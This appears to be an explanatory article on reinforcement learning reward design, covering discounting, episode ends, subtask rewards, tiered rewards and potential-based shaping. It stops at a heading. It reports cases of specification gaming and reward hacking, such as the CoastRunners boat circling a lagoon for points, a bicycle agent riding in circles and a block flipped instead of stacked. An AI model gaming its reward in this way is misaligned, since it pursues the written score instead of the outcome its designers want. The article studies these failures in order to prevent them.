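# Reward scale, time horizon and episode structure in reinforcement learning reward design

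## Rewards, returns, horizons and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, according to a rule the designer writes, and training favours behaviour that makes the sum of these numbers large. The sum depends on the size of the rewards for different parts of the task, the period over which they are added up, and where one attempt ends and the next begins. If these choices fit together badly, the agent may learn to repeat an easy part of the task endlessly, stall, or end the attempt early, because that behaviour has the largest sum or is the easiest to learn.

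OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course, and OpenAI had assumed that this score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way round the track and did not finish the race, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

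### States, actions, policies and rewards

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an agent and an environment that interact in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes a state, which is information about its situation, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. In the formal model, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, a requirement known as the Markov property. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

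For example, in *Cart Pole*, a small test problem from the widely used software library Gymnasium, the agent has to keep a pole from falling as it stands on a cart that runs along a track. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are pushing left and pushing right. The reward is 1 for every step. One policy is to push towards the side to which the pole is leaning, though this may not be a very good one.

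In CoastRunners, each target gives a subtask reward, which is a reward for completing part of a larger task. Sutton and Barto are wary of such rewards. They think a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because a program also rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them but lose the game. Designers still use subtask rewards because a reward that comes only at the end can be very hard to find.

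### The return and the discount factor

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with less weight on later ones. Writing R₁ for the reward at the first step, R₂ for the reward at the second, and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. The return weights a reward at step n by γ^(n−1), so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 at step 3 adds 8.1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full, which works when the task is sure to end. In a task that never ends, rewards of 1 per step and 2 per step would both sum to infinity, leaving the agent no basis for preferring the larger one. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite if the rewards are bounded.

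The discount factor γ is part of the statement of the task, because changing it can change which action is best even when the environment and the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example with a single choice between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives a reward of 200 at the fifth step, so its return is 200γ⁴. At γ = 0.4 this return is 5.12 and the left branch is better. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5 and the right branch is better. The two branches are equal at γ ≈ 0.47.

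A larger γ does not always favour the longer path, either. In the paper's other example, the left branch again gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The return on the right is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily to choose the right branch, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

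The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the usual way to express γ as a number of steps. It also equals the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. The horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. It is only a rough guide to how far ahead rewards still carry much weight, because their weight declines gradually. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps after the first still counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value. The horizon is much more sensitive to γ near 1, so rounding 0.998 up to 1 is a much bigger change than it looks. Samiei and colleagues tested ten discount factors, nine of them spaced so that the effective horizon roughly doubled from each to the next. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes the horizon from 2 steps to 4, and going from 0.996 to 0.998 takes it from about 256 to about 512.

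### Value functions and bootstrapping

A value function gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. Suppose Cart Pole has γ = 0.99 and no time limit. The value of an upright pole is then 100 under a policy that never drops it, but about 9.6 under a policy that drops it after ten more steps.

An agent seldom waits for all of those rewards before learning. Most algorithms therefore use bootstrapping, which replaces the rewards not yet observed with the agent's own estimate of future value. After one step with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate for the old state towards a target of r plus γ times its estimate for the new state. In Cart Pole, if the estimate for the new state is 100, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Bootstrapping is fast, but an error in one estimate spreads to others.

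### Episodes and how they end

An episode is one stretch of experience from a start state to an end, after which the environment resets. In Cart Pole, each episode begins with the cart near the centre and the pole almost upright. It can end in two ways that look alike in a log file but mean different things for the return.

Termination is an ending defined by the task itself. In Cart Pole, it happens when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. No reward counts after termination, so the value of the next state is zero by definition. Truncation is a stop imposed from outside on a task that could have continued. Cart Pole truncates at 500 steps, which caps the undiscounted return at 500 even for an agent that could balance the pole indefinitely. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* says that learning algorithms should bootstrap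 after a truncation but not after a termination. With the numbers above, an agent that is balancing well at step 500 should adjust its last estimate towards 100. If the code treats the truncation as a termination, the target is 1 instead.

A time limit can be a termination or a truncation, depending on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates tasks in which the agent must do as well as it can within a fixed period from tasks with no natural end, where the limit serves only to give the agent more varied experience in training. The limit is a termination in the first kind of task, where the agent needs to know how much time remains, and a truncation in the second.

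### An easy subtask and a hard task

An invented example combines these quantities. An agent can repeat an easy subtask that gives a reward of 1 every 4 steps. A hard task gives a reward of 20 once, at step 30, and ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to complete the hard task.

The easy subtask is a reward loop, a cycle of behaviour that returns to where it began and earns positive reward on the way. The lagoon in CoastRunners is another. Whether the loop or the hard task gives the higher return depends on the rewards of 1 and 20, the discount factor, and whether the loop can continue past step 30. The best policy in this running example will change as later calculations alter the size of the rewards, the horizon and the end of the episode.

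Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c does not change which policy is best. The return becomes cR₁ + γcR₂ + γ²cR₃ + …, which is c times the old return. This holds for every policy, so their ranking stays the same. In the running example, rewards of 10 and 200 pose the same problem as rewards of 1 and 20 at any discount factor, but rewards of 2 and 20 pose a different one because their ratio has changed. The constant must also apply to penalties. A designer who doubles the reward for a delivery but leaves the penalty for a collision alone has halved that penalty relative to the reward.

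The result concerns only the best policy, and many learning algorithms still behave differently when the rewards grow or shrink. It also doesn't cover adding a constant to every reward, which can change the best policy when episodes differ in length. But it does mean that doubling every score in CoastRunners would not have made finishing the race a better policy than circling in the lagoon.

### A wrong optimum and a learning failure

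Suppose an agent in the running example ends up repeating the easy subtask. This is a degenerate policy, meaning behaviour that earns a high return, or that learning settles on, without doing the intended task. It has two possible explanations, which call for opposite responses.

If the degenerate policy has the highest return, the reward design has the wrong optimum, and the agent has learned to do what the designer rewarded. Better exploration, a larger network or more training will only make it loop more reliably. If completing the hard task has the highest return but the agent has not learned to do it, the problem is a learning failure. This could easily happen here, since an agent acting at random may reach the reward of 1 within a few steps and never complete the thirty steps that lead to the 20. In that case, more exploration or training may well help, and rewriting the rewards may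 be unnecessary.

Watching the agent does not show which explanation is right. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on a teaching tool, demonstrates this with a grid world, a small board on which the agent moves from cell to cell and pits end the episode. The experimenter can edit the reward for falling into a pit, and falling in becomes the best policy once that reward exceeds 7.774. At a pit reward of 5, an agent that had not learned enough still went for the pit because it was a convenient shortcut. At 20 the agent also went for the pit, this time correctly. Value iteration, a method that computes the best policy from the rules of the environment, produced a policy that goes to the nearest pit, with a return of 16.86 from the start state. The learning algorithm arrived at the same policy in all ten runs with different random seeds. Telling the two cases apart requires computing the best policy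 and comparing the agent's behavior with it, which takes a couple of minutes on a small grid but cannot be done exactly for most tasks of practical interest.

CoastRunners looks like a wrong optimum, mainly because OpenAI states that circling scored more than completing the course in the normal way could. The comparison with human players is weaker evidence and would not be enough by itself, since the humans were presumably trying to win a race and may have missed plenty of points. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also conclude that the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy. They blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, and add that a very good algorithm finds the loophole, while a poor one may miss it and do something close to what the designer wanted.

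That corollary has experimental support. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports on nine flawed rewards in four environments, with agents trained on each flawed reward and then scored on the reward that expressed the real objective. For some of the nine, larger networks and longer training raised the flawed reward but lowered the true one, and the drop was sometimes abrupt as the network grew. For others, the true reward did not fall in this way, so a stronger learner will not always exploit a flaw in the reward.

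Reward hacking means optimising a reward as written at the expense of the outcome the designer wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes this from reward misspecification, in which the reward itself is flawed because it ranks outcomes differently from the designer's true preferences. A reward can be misspecified for years before any agent is good enough to hack it.

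Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle about a robot in a maze that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement, because escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1. The fast policy the designer wanted is optimal, but so is any slower policy that always escapes. A discount factor below 1 would break the tie by giving faster escapes a higher return.

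When two behaviors earn equal or nearly equal reward, an agent is likely to learn the easier one. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and whose reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. If the two blocks were about the same size, flipping would raise that face about as high as stacking would, with far less skill.

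Goal misgeneralisation can arise even when the reward is perfectly specified. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how an agent may learn an objective that matches the intended one in every situation during training but differs from it in new situations. Choosing better reward sizes, horizons and episode ends will not by itself prevent this.

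## Setting the relative size of rewards for subtasks

In the running example, the reward for the hard task is 20, which is twenty times the reward for the easy subtask. But the agent can do the hard task only once, so the 20 should be compared with the total reward the agent could get by repeating the easy subtask.

### When looping beats finishing

Suppose a subtask gives a reward r every k steps and the agent can repeat it without limit. The rewards arrive at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on, and the return from looping is

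rγ^(k−1) + rγ^(2k−1) + rγ^(3k−1) + … = rγ^(k−1)/(1−γ^k)

A single reward R at step n has a return of Rγ^(n−1). Looping has the higher return when

R < r·γ^(k−n)/(1−γ^k)

The running example has r = 1, k = 4, R = 20 and n = 30. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 24.6 and finishing about 14.9, so the optimal policy is to loop rather than finish. Raising R above about 33 or cutting r to 0.6 would correct this. The loop's value is roughly its reward per step times the effective horizon, here 0.25 × 100 = 25.

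If the hard task takes thirty steps whenever the agent begins it, the best policy is either to loop forever or to start the hard task at once. Looping for a while first gives a weighted average of the returns from those two policies, 24.6 and 14.9. For example, looping for 40 steps first gives about 18.

The result can depend on where the agent starts. With R = 30, an agent at the beginning does better by looping, because finishing is worth only 22.4, but an agent already halfway through the hard task does better by finishing, which is now worth 26.1. A designer who tests the agent only from the halfway point would conclude that the rewards are fine. With the original R = 20, even an agent one step from the end would do better by going back to the easy subtask, if it is no more than 20 steps away.

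The threshold of 33 also assumes that the designer has the right values for k and n and that the hard task always succeeds. If the agent finds a way to do the easy subtask in 2 steps instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 67. If half of its attempts at the hard task fail and end the episode with no reward, the threshold doubles to about 66. A safer calculation uses the fastest loop the environment allows and a pessimistic success rate. The threshold also depends on γ.

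### Sorting states into tiers

Designers often don't know k and n in advance. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for setting rewards that doesn't require them. The rule applies to tasks where each state is a goal, an obstacle such as lava, or background. Reaching a goal or an obstacle gives its reward once and ends the task.

Before choosing any rewards, Zhou and colleagues define which policies are better. This is easy when the result of every action is certain, because reaching the goal is better than hitting an obstacle and a quick route to the goal is better than a slow one. When results are uncertain, it may not be obvious whether, for example, a 5 percent higher chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8 percent higher chance of hitting an obstacle. They therefore rank only the policies that they can compare without a trade-off.

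One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs at some step. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. The designer wants a reward under which the best policy is always Pareto-optimal.

The intuitive design gives obstacles the lowest reward, background states a middling one and goals the highest. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards with this ordering for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava cell, and 90.5 percent of them led to a Pareto-dominated policy. Getting the order right was therefore far from enough in this grid. The percentage would vary with the grid and with how the rewards were drawn, so it doesn't estimate how often human designers go wrong.

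Their rule for three tiers is

r_obstacle < r_background/(1−γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from wandering among background states forever. The goal must be worth more than that, and the obstacle less.

The proof looks at what one more step of delay does to the return. If the agent spends t steps in background states before reaching the goal, its return is the sum of those t background rewards plus γ^t·r_goal. Spending one more step in the background changes the return by

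γ^t(1−γ)·[r_background/(1−γ) − r_goal]

Under the rule, this quantity is negative for goals and positive for obstacles, so every delay in reaching a goal lowers the return and every delay in hitting an obstacle raises it. A policy that dominates another therefore has a higher return, so the policy with the highest return cannot be dominated.

The rule does not include the distance to the goal because the agent receives the same background reward on the way to the goal as it does while wandering. But in the running example, the agent gives up the loop's rewards for the thirty steps it works on the hard task, so R has to exceed 33, not just the loop's value of 24.6.

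Three reward functions in the preprint of *Tiered Reward* (2022) illustrate the rule on the textbook grid, where γ = 0.9 and so 1/(1−γ) = 10.

| Lava | Background | Goal | Background × 10 | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| −1 | −0.1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | No |

In the last row, wandering forever has a return of −9. Ignoring the chance of slipping, stepping into a neighbouring lava cell has a return of −1, while walking to a goal three steps away has a return of −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71, so the agent gets a higher return by entering the lava. The rule is sufficient but not necessary. The middle row fails its strict inequality by lying exactly on the boundary, but still gives a Pareto-optimal policy.

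Pareto-optimality is a fairly weak guarantee. The two successful rewards in the table produce different policies, one of which accepts a higher risk of hitting the lava to reach the goal faster, and the rule does not rank one above the other. If every route to the goal carries some risk and the penalty for obstacles is large enough, a policy that never approaches the goal can also satisfy the rule. The designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

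### More than three tiers

A task with subgoals can have more tiers, one for each stage of progress. Writing H for 1/(1−γ), the rule for k tiers is

r₁ < H·r₂ < H²·r₃ < … < H^(k−1)·r_k ≤ 0

Every reward is now zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be more than H times as negative as that of the tier above. From any tier, the higher tiers act as goals and the lower ones as obstacles, so the best policy moves up quickly and avoids falling back. The agent can't accumulate positive reward by looping, because no state gives a positive reward.

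Zhou and colleagues tried this on Flag Grid, where an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The number of flags the agent holds defines five tiers, and the goal is the sixth. They set the goal's reward to 0 and each lower tier's reward to H times that of the tier above, minus 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the reward per step is −0.1 with four flags, −1.1 with three, and so on down to −1,111.1 with none.

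Zhou and colleagues compared the tier rewards with two alternatives, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return for each action in each state. One was a penalty of 1 per step with a reward of 1 at the goal. The other added potential-based shaping to that penalty. Shaping is an extra reward equal to γ times the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, where a potential is a number assigned to each state. They used the tier rewards as potentials, so the shaped agent had the same information about tiers.

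The agent learned fastest with Tiered Reward. With the shaped reward, it learned orders of magnitude more slowly than even with the plain step penalty. When potentials are negative and discounted, the agent earns a positive shaping reward for staying in the same tier. In the tier worth −111.1, for example, it earns 0.9 × (−111.1) + 111.1, or about 11 per step, which made it repeat familiar actions early in training. Learning with the shaped reward was slow partly because the agent's initial value estimates were zero. When Zhou and colleagues started all three agents with very high estimates, which encourage exploration, learning was still fastest with Tiered Reward.

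They also trained neural networks from images on three small navigation tasks, each with three tiers, and scored every agent on the tasks' original reward. Agents trained with Tiered Reward again learned fastest overall. In FourRooms, where the agent has to find gaps in walls, they learned more slowly at first than agents trained with the shaped reward, but later overtook them. Results there varied a great deal between random seeds.

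The comparison with the plain step penalty is not quite a fair test of the rule. In two of the three tasks, the tiers were based on each state's distance to the goal, so the tiered agent received information that the agent with only a step penalty did not. The shaped reward is the better comparison, but it represents only one choice of potentials, which had a known defect for learning. The experiments are good evidence that tiers are a useful way to give the agent what the designer knows, but weaker evidence that these ratios between tiers are the best ones.

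### Goal rewards and step penalties

A reward function can make the right policy optimal and still be slow to learn from. In the simplest case, the designer gives either a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, or a penalty of 1 for each step until the agent reaches the goal. With γ below 1, both make the shortest route optimal.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied how long Q-learning takes to reach a goal when all its estimates start at zero and actions are deterministic. According to the summary in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022), this time can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward, but under a step penalty it grows at worst in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

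The difference arises before the agent first reaches the goal. Under a goal reward, every estimate stays at zero during this period, so the agent can only wander at random until it reaches the goal. Under a step penalty, the estimate for any action it has tried drops to −1 or lower, while untried actions stay at 0. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tries one of the untried actions. If it goes in circles, the estimates for the actions it repeats keep falling until it leaves.

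In a companion paper, *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons give a worst-case bound proportional to n³ for n states, where a state may have many actions. They show that no algorithm can improve on this growth in general if it starts without knowing what its actions do, even if it builds a map as it goes. A goal reward can still be workable in environments milder than the worst case. For example, on a plain chain of 60 states, an agent that moves left or right at random reaches the far end in about 3,500 steps on average.

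*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), the journal version of their work, proves that changing the initial estimates instead of the reward also makes the problem tractable. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 20 at the goal gives the same values as a penalty of 1 per step, except that every value is 20 higher. Q-learning with the step penalty and initial estimates of 0 therefore behaves like Q-learning with a goal reward of 20 and initial estimates of 20. Both help because the agent starts with estimates that are too optimistic.

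More recent evidence comes from MountainCar, a test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) examines whether sending the agent back to the start at random moments speeds up learning. With a penalty of 1 per step on an enlarged version of the valley, how often the agent was reset made little difference, and the most frequent resets did slight harm. The paper attributes this to the penalty giving the agent information on every step, so that finding the goal is no longer the bottleneck.

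A step penalty needs an episode that ends at the goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this design with two others, a reward for being in the target and a penalty for distance from it, both with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps. For the step penalty, the paper adds a further penalty when the agent runs out of time, equal to the number of steps a reset would take. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a failed attempt receives a total penalty of 120. Failure needs some such penalty because a step penalty alone can encourage the agent to end the episode early without reaching the goal.

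### Choosing among rewards that are all correct

Sowerby and colleagues treat the choice of reward sizes as an optimisation problem. They start with the policy the designer wants and call a reward correct if that policy is optimal under it. On the textbook grid, only about 5,000 of 10 million random rewards were correct, and Q-learning learned much faster from some of the correct ones than from others. They use two measures to explain the difference.

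The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. If the gap is tiny, small errors in the agent's value estimates can make it choose the wrong action.

A reward's subjective discount is the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at that factor and at every factor between it and the agent's own γ. If it is low, the agent could make the right choices while looking only a few steps ahead. The subjective discount is a property of the reward, and the agent still learns with γ. On the textbook grid, agents tended to learn faster from rewards with a low subjective discount.

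Their method finds a good reward by solving a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The program chooses all the rewards, each between −1 and 1, to maximise the margin δ by which the target action in every state beats every other action. This margin must hold both at the agent's γ and at a chosen lower discount factor.

On the textbook grid, the best of the random rewards had a subjective discount of about 0.55, while the program could find rewards that brought it practically to zero. One of the program's rewards led to 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, about 6 percent more than the 83,666 for the grid's original reward. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest possible one. Sowerby and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a kind of regularisation.

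Sowerby and colleagues' clearest experiment uses a chain of 60 states, with the start at the left end, the goal at the right and γ = 0.95. Under the goal reward, a wasted step at the start delays the reward of 1 and lowers the return by 0.0024. Under the step penalty, it lowers the return by 0.0485, twenty times as much. Combining the goal reward and the step penalty adds these reductions together. The researchers then placed 19 subgoals along the chain, one every three states.

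| Reward on the 60-state chain | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | undefined, as the action gap is below their minimum of 0.01 |
| −1 per step, 0 at the goal | 0.925 |
| −1 per step, 1 at the goal | 0.924 |
| The same, with −0.7 at every subgoal | 0.951 |
| The same, with subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.823 |
| A separately chosen reward for every state | 0.213 |

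Giving every subgoal the same reward made learning slower than having no subgoal rewards at all. Learning was significantly faster with rising rewards than with equal ones.

Equal rewards probably did poorly because they make looping almost as good as walking to the goal. An agent that hops back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour receives an average reward of −0.85 per step, while one that walks towards the goal receives about −0.9. Walking is the better policy only because the agent eventually reaches the goal. By my calculation from these rewards, hopping forever from the first subgoal has a return of about −17.1, and walking to the goal has a return of about −17.0. An agent that has not yet found the goal has no reason to prefer walking. Rising rewards remove the problem because the next subgoal always gives a larger reward than the last.

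Rewarding every state does not by itself make learning fast. Sowerby and colleagues also tested a dense reward that was correct but had an action gap close to zero, and the agent learned much more slowly from it than from the dense reward that the program had designed. In the designed version, all intermediate rewards were negative, so that the agent would not gain more from collecting them than from reaching the goal.

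These results come from small environments and a simple algorithm. The more serious limitation is that the linear program requires the target policy and a model of how every action changes the state, and a designer who has both could often program the behaviour directly. In part of the later *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), an expert also starts with the optimal policy and designs rewards to help a learner find it faster. In another part, the agent designs its own reward signals without an expert.

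### Where a subtask reward should arrive

Leaving a necessary subtask unrewarded can also keep agents from learning the full task. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained teams of agents on a grid where one agent has to block a laser so that the others can cross. The agents were rewarded for reaching the exit but not for crossing. Two algorithms built to discover subgoals did no better than an ordinary one. The researchers suspect that these algorithms can only discover subgoals that already carry a reward. Both algorithms completed the task when the researchers added a reward for crossing.

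On a smaller map, they varied the delay between crossing a laser and receiving the reward for it. An immediate reward led to much faster learning than no reward, and each added step of delay, up to four, made the resulting policy worse. They used potential-based shaping to keep the optimal policy unchanged, so the delay presumably affected only learning. A subtask reward of the right size may therefore do little good if it arrives late.

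### The price of a general rule

Tiered Reward requires much less knowledge than the linear program, since its values do not depend on how actions change the state. But the designer must sort the states into tiers beforehand, and a bad sorting can lead the agent to avoid the goal. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is in a state where it receives a reward of −1 per step and can stay forever, for a discounted total of −100. To reach the goal, it must first pass through a state in the tier below. Under Tiered Reward, that state's reward must be lower than −100, so a single step there is worse than never reaching the goal. Flag Grid avoids this problem because its tiers are based on how many flags the agent holds, and the agent doesn't lose a flag by walking in the wrong direction.

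The other difficulty is that the rewards grow quickly with the number of tiers. At γ = 0.99, each tier's reward must be more than 100 times that of the tier above. In Zhou and colleagues' five-tier example, the rewards are 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. Many neural-network algorithms need rewards in a narrow range. If these rewards are rescaled to between −1 and 0, those of the two best tiers differ by about one millionth. With nine tiers, the difference is around 10⁻¹⁴, which gives the agent practically no reason to prefer the goal to the tier just below it.

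This probably explains why extra tiers did not always help. In simple grid worlds, learning became faster as Zhou and colleagues added tiers. In FourRooms, five tiers worked best and each further increase made learning worse, even though the researchers had set the discount factor γ to 0.5 to keep the rewards small. At γ = 0.5, a tier needs only twice the penalty of the one above, but at γ = 0.9 it needs ten times the penalty, so tiers calculated with a low γ break the rule if the agent trains with a high one.

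With only three tiers, a background reward of 0, an obstacle reward of −1 and a goal reward of 1 satisfy the rule at every γ. But this removes the step penalty and the exploration it encourages. A small penalty of 0.005 per step restores both, and at γ = 0.99 an obstacle reward of −1 is still low enough, because wandering forever gives a discounted return of −0.5.

The ratios have to be large because a single sum is being used to express an order of priority. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which Zhou and colleagues mention as a different line of work, keeps a separate reward for each objective. In the running example, a lexicographic version would compare policies first on whether they complete the hard task and use the easy subtask only to break ties. A constrained version would maximise the easy rewards among policies that complete the hard task often enough. In both versions,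 the designer doesn't have to work out that 20 should have been 33, but does need a learning algorithm that can handle more than one objective. For the constrained version, the designer must also choose a threshold for "often enough".

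## Rewarding progress without rewarding repetition

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how fast the agent can repeat the easy subtask, which the designer may not know. The designer can instead write the subtask reward so that repetition earns nothing at any speed, either by taking the reward back when the agent undoes its progress or by giving it only once.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

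In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

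Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. A circular lap with a radius of 20 metres brings it about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back, so each lap earns about 40. Twenty-five laps earn about as much as riding to the goal, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle.

The other early case comes from robot soccer. As Parr (2024) retells it in his lecture slides, *Shaping*, the designers wanted a player that scores goals and added a reward for getting the ball. The agent learned to "vibrate" beside the ball, touching it continually without ever trying to score. Parr gives no numbers, so this is weaker evidence than the bicycle case, but the mechanism is the same. The agent lost no reward when it moved off the ball and earned another when it moved back.

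Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row gives −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent can then gain 1 every two moves by going forward and back forever, which eventually adds up to more than any finite reward at the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the two moves together give −2, as they did before the designer added anything.

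### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that lack this balance, and proved that a general form of the correction leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), usually higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

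F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ = 1, each step forward gains 3 and each step back loses 3.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on robot locomotion, contrasts potential-based shaping with direct shaping, in which the agent receives the value of the potential Φ itself at each step. The agent can then keep collecting reward by standing still in a good state, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for improving its state.

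The extra rewards cancel when the agent adds them up. Write s₀ for the start state and s_n for the state after n steps. The return multiplies the extra reward at step n by γ^(n−1), which gives

γ^n·Φ(s_n) − γ^(n−1)·Φ(s_(n−1))

The first term at each step is the same as the second term at the next step, with the opposite sign. Over N steps, everything cancels except the two ends, and the total is

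γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. It depends on where the agent started, where it stopped and how long it took, but not on the route. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, so every policy receives the same total of −Φ(s₀). Telescoping is also useful in step-by-step rewards for language models.

### Why the best policy stays the same

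The proof uses action values. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E is the average over possible next states and r is the reward:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ·max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

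Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms on the right are the shaped reward. The whole line is therefore the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in the place of Q*. For γ below 1 this equation has only one solution, so the action values in the shaped task must be

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action. If two actions in a state were worth 12 and 10 and the state's potential is 7, they are now worth 5 and 3. The agent still prefers the first by the same margin. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original. At γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that this state's potential be 0.

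Ng and colleagues also proved that only potential-based extra rewards are safe in every environment. Suppose there are two routes from A to B, without discounting, and an extra reward adds 3 on the upper route and 1 on the lower. No potential could produce this, because both totals would have to equal Φ(B) − Φ(A). The extra reward does no harm if the lower route was originally better by 5, but if it was better by only 1, the extra reward makes the upper route better by 1.

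A designer who knows the environment has more freedom to change the reward without changing the best policy. For example, they can lower the reward for an action that was already a bad choice in every state, which potential-based shaping generally cannot do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve optimal policies. The linear program of Sowerby and colleagues also uses this freedom, so unlike potential-based shaping, it needs a model of how every action changes the state.

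### Shaping in the running example

Suppose the easy subtask in the running example is to knock down some targets, which later stand up again. The designer removes the reward of 1 and sets the potential to 1 while the targets are down and 0 while they are up. If the agent knocks them down at step 4 and they stand up again at step 6, the extra rewards at γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| Step | Targets | Extra reward | Weight in the return | Contribution |
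|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fall | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0.9703 | 0.9606 |
| 5 | Stay down | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 | 0.9606 | −0.0096 |
| 6 | Return | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9510 | −0.9510 |

The contributions sum to zero however long the targets stay down, so the designer no longer needs to know that the loop takes 4 steps. Looping forever is now worth 0 instead of 24.6, while the hard task is still worth 14.9.

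The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out, and Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes do. Without it, the extra rewards would be 1, 0 and −1. These sum to zero without discounting, but an agent with γ = 0.99 gives slightly more weight to the gain because it comes first. Each loop then gains the agent about 0.019, and looping forever is worth about 0.49, which is too little to matter next to 14.9. But with a potential of 100 instead of 1, looping forever would be worth about 49, and the agent would go back to looping.

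### Choosing a potential

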